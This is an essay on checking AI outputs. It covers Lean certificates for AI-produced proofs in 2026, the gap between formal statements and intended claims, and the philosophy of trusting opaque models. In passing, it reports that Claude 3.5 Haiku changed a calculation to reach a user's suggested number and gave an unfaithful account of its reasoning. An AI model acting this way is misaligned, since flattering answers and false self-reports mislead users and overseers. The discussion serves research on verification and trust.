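Lean can accept a file whose proof has gaps. The keyword "sorry" makes it accept a missing step, with a warning, and a user can add any assumption as an axiom. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a review of one release of machine-checked results, looked for both. The main files contained no "sorry" and used only Lean's three standard axioms. The release also included a setup for rechecking the proofs with an independent kernel.

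The method works for proofs that nobody could check by hand. Anthropic describes a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its model Claude wrote largely autonomously, using 29,511 smaller theorems.

### Results from autumn 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can develop a singularity. The fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time, although its total energy stays finite. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and verify a Lean version.

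OpenAI's models then proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. It implies that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so they are usually much less concentrated than at their peak. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. Yang Liang (2026) reported for the Chinese site DoNews that OpenAI obtained a proof for every dimension on 18 October and a Lean version the next day. For another result announced at the same time, on the mathematical foundations of quantum chromodynamics, OpenAI relied on expert review instead.

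In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used AI heavily to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations can also develop a singularity with no outside force. They built an approximate solution numerically and then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao (2026) outlines this method in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof also has a Lean version.

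Proof assistants can also check claims about software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), and show that each program will finish without a crash or memory error on any input under 64 megabytes. Testing could not establish this, because even an 8-byte input has 2⁶⁴ possible values, and a computer trying a million of them per second would need almost 600,000 years.

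### Whether the statement says what was meant

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but a person has to judge whether that statement is the intended one. If it isn't, Lean gives no error message, and the resulting theorem is, in noze's words, "true and off target".

It is easy to make mistakes when translating a claim into Lean. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0. Someone who represents a bank balance as a natural number can prove that it never falls below zero, however much the customer withdraws. Lean's "if" is also the material conditional, so if a theorem's assumptions contradict one another, any conclusion follows. Anyone who translates an everyday "if" into Lean's has therefore adopted textbook logic's reading of it before Lean checks the proof.

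In early October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, and 42 percent of them came with complete Lean proofs. A few days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

Sometimes the Lean proof covers only part of a paper's claims. In December, OpenAI posted six papers on spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. That proof doesn't cover the papers' broader claims, including that infinitely many such spaces exist.

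A correct formal statement can also differ from the question people cared about. The official wording of the Clay prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations allows an outside force, but most experts had in mind a fluid without one. Howlett (2026) explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that three mathematicians soon proved OpenAI's method could not work without a contrived force unlike anything in nature. Luis Silvestre said in September that "the Clay Problem is settled, but the main problem" is not. Buckmaster and Alpöge settled the version without a force two months later. Checking OpenAI's proof could not have revealed the difference between the two versions, because the proof was correct.

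### The written proof beside the formal one

Many AI-generated results consist of a paper in English and a Lean proof. It is tempting to assume that Lean has checked the paper, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that it may not have. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that

*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1

and asked for that argument in Lean. The faulty proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the expression equals 1. The correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), neither of which is negative when *x* ≥ −1. The model used the correct factors, and Lean accepted its proof. The theorem was true all along, but the user's argument for it was still wrong.

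Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In one lemma of the paper, controlling *m* derivatives of a solution requires *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem is weaker, requiring *m* + 5, and uses a different calculation. They accept that the Lean proof shows the theorem to be correct, but argue that it does not establish that the paper is right. They do not claim that the paper is wrong.

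They also argue that resolving ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop and which no algorithm can solve. This result concerns the worst possible texts, so it is little evidence about how often a careful translation of an ordinary paper would fail.

The problem resembles unfaithful written reasoning. In both cases, a reader sees a plausible text beside a correct answer and assumes that one supports the other. But with Lean, the reader can compare the text with the proof, whereas most of the computation behind a chain of thought is hidden.

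### The world, and the reader's understanding

A machine-checked argument is valid, but it is sound only if its premises are true. The proofs about software libraries assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. If a real processor behaves differently, a program could crash despite the proof. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing the model and writing the specification. The Navier–Stokes equations are also a model, one that treats a fluid as continuous. OpenAI points out that no real fluid can move infinitely fast. The theorem is therefore about where the equations stop describing fluids, and it doesn't predict that any real fluid will reach infinite speed.

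A check also doesn't provide understanding. Tao ranked three November results by how well mathematicians understood them. A proof about the Euler equations was already readable. The Navier–Stokes proof without a force had a clear strategy but still needed a professional write-up. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which Alpöge produced with an internal AI model, existed only as an enormous Lean file, and mathematicians were trying to extract its strategy. Someone who trusts Lean's kernel can know that the hypothesis is true without knowing why. This may be acceptable for software, since few users want to know why a library doesn't crash, but mathematicians usually want a proof to give them ideas for the next problem.

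### Outputs with weaker checks

Most answers people ask language models for have no formal proof, but some are still much easier to check than others.

A program comes closest to a proof because anyone can run it on test cases, but passing them shows only that it works for those cases. Tests also miss rules that nobody wrote down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that software can break such rules without triggering the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a shop's website that accepts a single-use voucher twice will not crash. If a model reads a request too literally, as reasoning models often read "some" and "or", its tests may contain the same misreading. In that case, the user's own examples are a better check than the model's.

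The wording of a quotation is even easier to check, by searching the source for it. Readers must infer whether the passage supports the claim, and weak support can look adequate when the claim is plausible. Missing references are harder to find than false ones, because there is nothing to look up. A mathematician interviewed in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* recognised very similar ideas in earlier work that an AI-generated proof had not credited, an omission that only someone who knew the literature could have noticed.

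Rerunning the code behind a causal estimate will catch a mistake in copying the result, but not an interval that is too narrow. A program can also check whether the effect is identifiable under the analyst's causal graph, which would catch the most common reasoning error in CausalDS. But no program can determine from the same data whether the graph is right. A randomised trial would remove the need to assume that it is, but would cost much more.

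A user can partly check a model's probabilities by testing whether they add up. A large gap is a warning of error, as Potash found. Judging whether its 70 percent forecasts are accurate requires many such forecasts and a record of how often the events happened.

A judgement call, such as which of two candidates to hire, has no known correct answer and often no agreed standard. A user can test the advice for framing and anchoring effects by rewording the question or removing an irrelevant number, but advice that stays the same may still be bad. Experience is the only remaining check, and it is slow and incomplete because the employer has to wait to see how the chosen candidate performs and never learns how the other would have done.

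## Whether a model's output is a reason to believe or act

A user who can't check a model's answer, such as its advice on which of two candidates to hire, still has to decide how much weight to give it. Philosophers treat this as a question about reasons, but the word "reason" has two meanings, and an output could supply a reason in more than one way.

### Normative and motivating reasons

A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of a belief or an action. A motivating reason is the consideration on which an agent acts. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, illustrate the difference with the example of John, who thinks he may have caught a blood-borne disease. When a donation van visits his university, he gives blood because he knows that the service will test it and tell him the result. His wish to find out is his motivating reason. It explains his donation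 but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could have done the same test without putting recipients at risk. That risk was a normative reason against donating, although it didn't influence John.

The distinction also applies to beliefs. A shop's dark windows are a normative reason to believe that it is closed, whether or not anyone notices them. Someone who believes it is closed because of a dream has a bad motivating reason. Research on the internal computation of language models studies what produced an answer, which is the closest thing a model has to a motivating reason. A user deciding whether to accept the answer, however, needs to know whether there are normative reasons to accept it.

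### What an output could contribute

Suppose a patient develops a rash after starting an antibiotic and asks a model whether the drug caused it. The model answers that it probably did, because the rash began three days after the first dose and the patient has started nothing else new. There are three different claims one could make about this output:

- The answer is itself a reason to believe that the drug was the cause, as a doctor's word would be.
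- The answer is evidence that such a reason exists. If the model is usually right about questions like this, something about the case probably does point to the drug.
- The steps contain reasons that the patient can assess. The timing of the rash counts in favour of the drug being the cause, whoever mentions it.

The timing would still be a reason if the model were unreliable, or if it had reached its answer in some way other than the written steps, just as a machine-checked proof is a good proof wherever it came from. But the patient has to be able to judge the steps. Someone who doesn't know how soon drug rashes usually appear can't tell how strongly three days supports the answer, and so has to treat the answer itself as evidence and ask how often the model is right. A patient who can judge the timing should avoid counting it twice, because the model's answer may be based on the timing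 and so add little further evidence.

### Reliability

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, explain it with an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman. A novice and an expert birdwatcher both see a pink-spotted flycatcher and believe it is one. The novice is guessing, while the expert is matching the bird against a large store of memories. Only the expert's belief is justified, even though the expert couldn't describe exactly how they recognized the bird. Smart and colleagues compare the expert to a neural network trained on millions of bird pictures. Nobody can say exactly how the network identifies a flycatcher, but people can be justified in believing its output because it is nearly always right.

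In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations too complex for anyone to follow, and called the result computational reliabilism. *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen 2023) lists the kinds of evidence that Durán and Formanek accept in place of understanding. Researchers can verify and validate the results, test whether they survive small changes, check the record of past successes and failures, and draw on expert knowledge. Durán and Karin Jongsma later extended the view to medicine. On their account, a doctor may trust a chemotherapy dose because a reliable system recommended it.

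This sets a higher standard than a good test score. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman 2026) gives the example of a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. The program might do well on a technical test, but Durán would not count it as reliable, because experts have good grounds to think that the shape of a face does not indicate criminality.

Reliabilism is harder to apply to a language model than to a bird classifier because the same model does so many different things. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Any process belongs to many kinds, each with its own success rate. GPT-5.5 did far better on the instrument tasks in CausalDS than on the front-door tasks, so there is no useful answer to whether it is reliable on causal questions. A sensible rule is to use the narrowest description of the question for which there are enough test results,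 but many everyday questions have no test results.

Smart and colleagues accept reliabilism about belief but object to using it to justify decisions with serious consequences for other people. Their example is a risk score that influences how long someone stays in prison. The prisoner can't tell the model about extenuating circumstances, and the re-arrest rate among 10,000 similar prisoners doesn't explain why this one would offend again. They argue that a moral justification also requires that people can challenge the decision and that someone is accountable for it. They propose a moral "wrapper" of human procedures around the model to provide both.

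With a chatbot, anyone can add new information and ask it to reconsider, but a changed answer doesn't always mean that the model has responded to a good argument. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, altered a calculation to reach the number the user had suggested. A prisoner also needs someone with the authority to change the decision.

A reliabilist can accept most of this by separating justification for believing from justification for acting, as Buijsman does. A parole board may be justified in believing that a prisoner will probably offend again, and still do wrong by refusing to hear the prisoner's side. The objection limits what reliability can justify, but it doesn't refute reliabilism about belief.

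### Testimony

In *The Testimony Gap* (2025), Sparrow and Flenady argue that a machine's answer can't be a reason in the way that a doctor's word is. They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of assertion, in which asserting something means taking responsibility for it. Someone who says that a wire is made of copper is committed to its conducting electricity and to its not being aluminium. They must also defend the claim to anyone who disputes it, and act accordingly. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old confidently announces that the house is on fire without understanding what the words mean, and isn't about to grab a favourite toy and run.

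Most writers on the ethics of AI agree that machines are not morally responsible for anything. If they are right, Brandom's account implies that machines can't assert anything either. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's outputs are "evidentially worthless" unless a human being vouches for them.

One reply is that instruments give people reasons without asserting anything. A thermometer reading of 40 degrees is a reason to call a doctor. Brandom himself discusses a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. The parrot makes no claim, but Brandom allows that a listener can infer from its reliable squawks that something red is nearby. Sparrow and Flenady compare AI outputs to these squawks. They answer that people trust instruments because other people, such as designers and regulators, have vouched for them. They also accept that a person of sound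 judgement may be able to vouch for a machine without a complete explanation of how it works, after observing for long enough that it is reliable.

With that concession, the two sides nearly agree. A thermometer's readings follow the temperature whether or not anyone has accepted responsibility for them, so "worthless" is too strong. Most people learn that the readings are accurate because someone vouches for them, but the vouching doesn't make them accurate. If Brandom is right, the argument shows that a model's answer is evidence rather than testimony.

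The difference matters most when the answer is wrong. A doctor who misinforms a patient has to answer for it, which gives doctors a reason to be careful. A user who passes on a model's claim has asserted it, and Sparrow and Flenady argue that saying "the machine said so" does not remove the user's responsibility. But many users cannot check what they pass on, so it may be unfair to blame them. Sparrow and Flenady call this problem the testimony gap.

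They grant that ChatGPT can sometimes report that red things are coloured and not green, but point out that it can't stop at a red light or take responsibility for failing to. Language models now also work as agents that carry out actions, so only their point about responsibility still stands. The comparison with instruments is also limited, because a thermometer measures one thing, whereas a language model will produce a sentence about almost anything, including many subjects on which nobody can vouch for it.

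### Deferring to an opaque expert

People often accept conclusions that they can't evaluate. They leave their homes because forecasters predict a hurricane, without understanding the forecast. *AI and the expert* (Ross, 2022) argues that this kind of deference to experts is a good model for using opaque AI. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that it is rational to defer to an expert if you haven't done the inquiry yourself, couldn't do it, and can't judge the evidence. Patients rarely understand a doctor's reasoning, but they know that licensing bodies check doctors' training. Ross concludes that people want transparency mainly as a sign of trustworthiness, and that institutions could provide another sign by testing AI systems.

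Ross adapts Hardwig's conditions to decide when an opaque model may do important work. The conditions are that no human or transparent model has done the task on the required scale, that no transparent model could do it as well in practice, and that the opaque model can't be explained in the time available. Ross acknowledges that many systems already in use may fail these conditions. The conditions can also be hard to apply. For example, doctors already answer questions about rashes, but a service that answered millions a day would arguably be doing something no group of doctors has done.

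A patient who doubts one doctor can ask another, who trained elsewhere and may miss different things. Asking the same model again is a weaker check, because both answers come from the same parameters.

Koskinen doubts that opaque AI can have the place in science that experts do. In a large collaboration nobody can check everything, so researchers have to trust one another. Koskinen follows Annette Baier in distinguishing trust from mere reliance, since a colleague who fakes data betrays you, whereas a rope that breaks only disappoints you. Instruments fit into this arrangement because some person understands each one and takes responsibility for it, and users can trust that person as someone crossing a bridge trusts its engineers. But the calculations in many AI systems are too fast and complex for any human to follow, so nobody fills that role. Koskinen thinks Durán and Formanek describe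 scientists' practice well but leave out who is responsible.

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that "taking responsibility" can mean two things. If it requires fully understanding how something works inside, parents can't take responsibility for a three-year-old, though they commonly have a moral and legal duty to. Researchers couldn't take responsibility for their own conclusions either, since they don't fully know how their minds reach them. In a weaker sense, it means designing, monitoring and controlling a system so that it is reliable, which developers can do without following every calculation.

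The comparison with researchers is convincing, but the one with children is less so. A parent's liability ensures that someone pays for a window the child breaks, but it doesn't make what the child says more credible. Scientists can't see into one another's minds, so they rely on outside checks such as peer review and replication, and they can apply similar checks to a model. Peters concedes that the current checks on models may not be as thorough. These checks hardly matter for some uses, such as generating hypotheses, because where a hypothesis came from is unimportant if scientists then test it properly.

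### Whether it matters that the process is not human

If a model's answers are as good as an expert's, the difference in how it reaches them may seem irrelevant. Human processes are opaque too, as the birdwatcher shows. Babic and colleagues add the case of paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. A patient would be applying a double standard if they took paracetamol but refused a model's well-tested diagnosis just because no doctor would have reached it that way.

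Tests show how reliable a process is only on cases like the ones tested. Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, imagines a system that distinguishes dogs from wolves, with a high reported success rate. All the wolves in its training pictures were standing in snow, so the system classifies an animal as a wolf if the background is snowy. Someone who wants to adopt an animal sees only the percentage chance that it is a dog. If it is a wolf photographed on grass, that percentage could be dangerously wrong.

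Real systems have made equally strange mistakes. Buijsman mentions Tesla software that mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed the car on a highway, an error a driving examiner would not think to test a learner for. Koskinen describes an experiment by Brown and colleagues (2018), who designed a small, colourful patch that made image classifiers label a scene as a toaster almost regardless of what else was in it.

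Natural processes can fail in the same way, so the problem isn't that the process is artificial. Smart and colleagues give the example of dragonflies, which find water by its polarised light and sometimes die in pools of oil, because oil polarises light even more. But people know a good deal about where human experts go wrong, partly because their own minds are similar. If a zoologist can tell a wolf from a dog in snow, we can safely assume that the zoologist can also do it on grass. The same test score from an unfamiliar process is weaker evidence about new cases. How a model works is therefore useful evidence of how far its test results generalise, though it matters less as the tests become more varied.

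A calculation shows how this can change a decision. Suppose that 30 percent of patients with certain symptoms have a disease, and that a doctor should treat a patient if the probability of disease is above 60 percent. (That threshold is correct if treating a healthy patient does one and a half times as much harm as leaving a sick one untreated.) On familiar cases, a model is right 90 percent of the time, both for patients who have the disease and for those who don't. After it gives a positive answer, Bayes' rule gives

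P(disease) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.79,

so the doctor should treat. Now suppose that the patient is of a kind that was rare in the tests, and that the model is right only 65 percent of the time about such patients. The same positive answer gives

P(disease) = (0.3 × 0.65) / (0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.35) = 0.44,

and the doctor should not treat. The answer is a reason to believe in the disease in both cases, because it raises the probability from 30 percent. With the unfamiliar patient it isn't a strong enough reason to act on. The model would have to be right about 78 percent of the time to bring the probability up to the threshold.

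An overall score can hide this. If one patient in five is of the unfamiliar kind, the model is right 85 percent of the time overall, and the probability after a positive answer is 71 percent. A doctor who can't tell which kind of patient this is should use that figure and treat. A doctor who recognises that the patient is of the unfamiliar kind should use 44 percent instead, if the accuracy for such patients is known. Often it isn't, because nobody has tested the model on enough of them.

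People adjust poorly to differences in a system's accuracy even when they know the numbers. In a study by Yin and colleagues that Buijsman reports, people agreed with a system 81 percent of the time when told it was 95 percent accurate, and 75 percent of the time when told it was 60 percent accurate. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to spot deceptive hotel reviews with advice from a system that was right 86 percent of the time. People were right 55.5 percent of the time without the advice and 53.9 percent with it, largely because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. Professionals can also rely too much on a system. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua, 181 recruiters judged job candidates less accurately with help from an 85 percent accurate system than from a 75 percent accurate one, apparently because they made less effort with the better system.

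Buijsman concludes that an accurate system can fail to improve decisions, or make them worse, so even someone who cares only about outcomes has a reason to want explanations. The evidence doesn't show that explanations would solve the problem, and Buijsman accepts that current ones typically fall short.

### What decision-makers owe to other people

The doctor and the patient both want the correct diagnosis, but when a decision goes against someone's interests, that person may be entitled to more than a good chance that it was right. Babic and colleagues imagine a man called Tom who wants to know why an automated system has placed him low in the queue for a kidney transplant.

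A common way to answer is to use a program such as LIME, which fits a simple formula to the system's behaviour near Tom's case and lists the factors with the most weight in it. Babic and colleagues object that Tom expects a motivating reason and doesn't get one, because the formula is a separate model that agrees with the system only around his case. The formula isn't a good normative reason either, because the method doesn't track what is morally relevant.

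Babic and colleagues think that Tom should get a justification instead. It would refer to facts such as how much he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how he compares with other patients, and to principles such as ignoring race. They compare this with an appeal court, which considers whether the reasons in the judgment support the decision and doesn't try to find out what really moved the trial judge. They conclude that people can trust a reliable system whose decisions are justifiable, even if nobody can explain how it works.

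Two of their examples support this. In one, a simple and otherwise fair algorithm for allocating organs also lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. Everyone can understand this algorithm, and understanding it makes people trust it less. In the other, a queue places 50 older white patients in poor health ahead of 50 young Black patients in good health. An outsider who knows nothing about the program behind this queue can still see that it is hard to justify.

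The view is weak because a decision made on bad grounds can still have a good justification. Suppose Tom has a heart condition that justifies his low place, but the system put him there because of his postcode. The justification would be true, but Tom would still have a complaint. Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote that an appeal court would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe, so the motivating reason matters in at least that case.

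Behrends, Basl and Grant, in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, offer an account of Tom's complaint. They argue that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties. Some of the duties are practical and others concern evidence, where their topics include ignoring available evidence and using morally inadmissible evidence. They think the violations weigh heavily against opaque systems. If Tom is owed consideration of his medical condition, a list of good reasons assembled afterwards can't show that he received it.

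Defenders of justifiability could answer that the postcode's influence would eventually show up in outcomes. An auditor could compare patients who differ only in postcode, or change the postcode in a test case and see whether the patient's place in the queue changes. These checks work well for a factor that someone already suspects, but badly for an unusual combination of factors that affects only a few people. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* nevertheless recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, on the grounds that the explanations people want are difficult or impossible to extract from these systems.

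Buijsman suggests avoiding the choice by changing the system's role so that a person can explain the final decision without referring to the opaque system. For example, a transplant team might use a model to search Tom's records for overlooked test results, and then rank him on those results. The team could then give Tom the reasons it acted on, which would both justify the decision and honestly explain it. This depends on the team doing its own thinking, and the recruiters show how easily a good system can discourage that.

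### Whether a system has reasons of its own

Even when a system makes the decision itself, we may be able to say something true and useful about its reasons. Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions* starts from Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict something's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. For example, the easiest way to predict a chess computer's moves is to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. On this view, attributing a belief to the computer is justified because it helps us predict what the computer will do, and requires no claim about its internal workings.

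Zerilli applies this to a neural network that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Suppose its behaviour fits the rule that offenders over 21 whose offences score above 8 out of 10 for seriousness are high-risk, along with similar rules about past offences and good conduct. Anyone who knows these rules can predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence of seriousness 7 will get a low score, and can judge whether the rules are acceptable. If the network linked high risk to Hispanic heritage, that would be enough to challenge its decision in law without tracing the calculation. Human officials explain their decisions in terms of beliefs and aims, and Zerilli sees no general reason to demand more of a machine doing the same job.

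On this account, an explanation must be short enough to understand and must predict what the system will do. An explanation that meets these conditions lets someone with the relevant knowledge judge whether a decision was right, but it doesn't make the decision right. Still, the account addresses part of Tom's complaint, because a rule that predicts his place from his postcode would give him information that a list of medical facts leaves out.

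Zerilli's requirement that an explanation let people predict a system's behavior is especially useful for language models, which write their own explanations. He assumes that the systems he discusses are too simple to have deceptive motives, but a language model's account of its reasoning can be false even without them. Claude 3.5 Haiku's written account of its cosine calculation fails Zerilli's test, because nobody could have predicted from it that the result would change with the user's suggestion.

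Philosophers disagree about whether such explanations give a system's reasons in any stronger sense. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues start from the premise that people use AI systems because they work so well, and argue that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its own practical reasons. In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff rejects the view that the available methods reveal a model's reasons, and names Zerilli as one defender of that view.

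For many purposes, we don't need to settle whether a system has reasons of its own. In *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues consider a person who has to take responsibility for a decision and disagrees with the system's recommendation. If the system gives only a verdict, the person can do little except compare its record with their own. If it gives a reason, such as an abnormal blood test, the person can look at the test. The test counts in favour of the recommendation even if the system has no reasons of its own and the test had nothing to do with its output. The system's own reasons matter more to someone like Tom, who wants to know what the decision depended on.

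Language models also make justifications easy to produce, since they can argue fluently for contradictory answers. A hospital could probably get a model to argue for putting Tom in position 57, and then for putting him in position 12. Babic and colleagues want people to write the justifications, because they doubt that a machine can or should decide between competing values. Even if a person writes the justification, Tom would do well to ask what change in his condition would have moved him up the queue, and whether patients who differ from him in that way are ahead of him.
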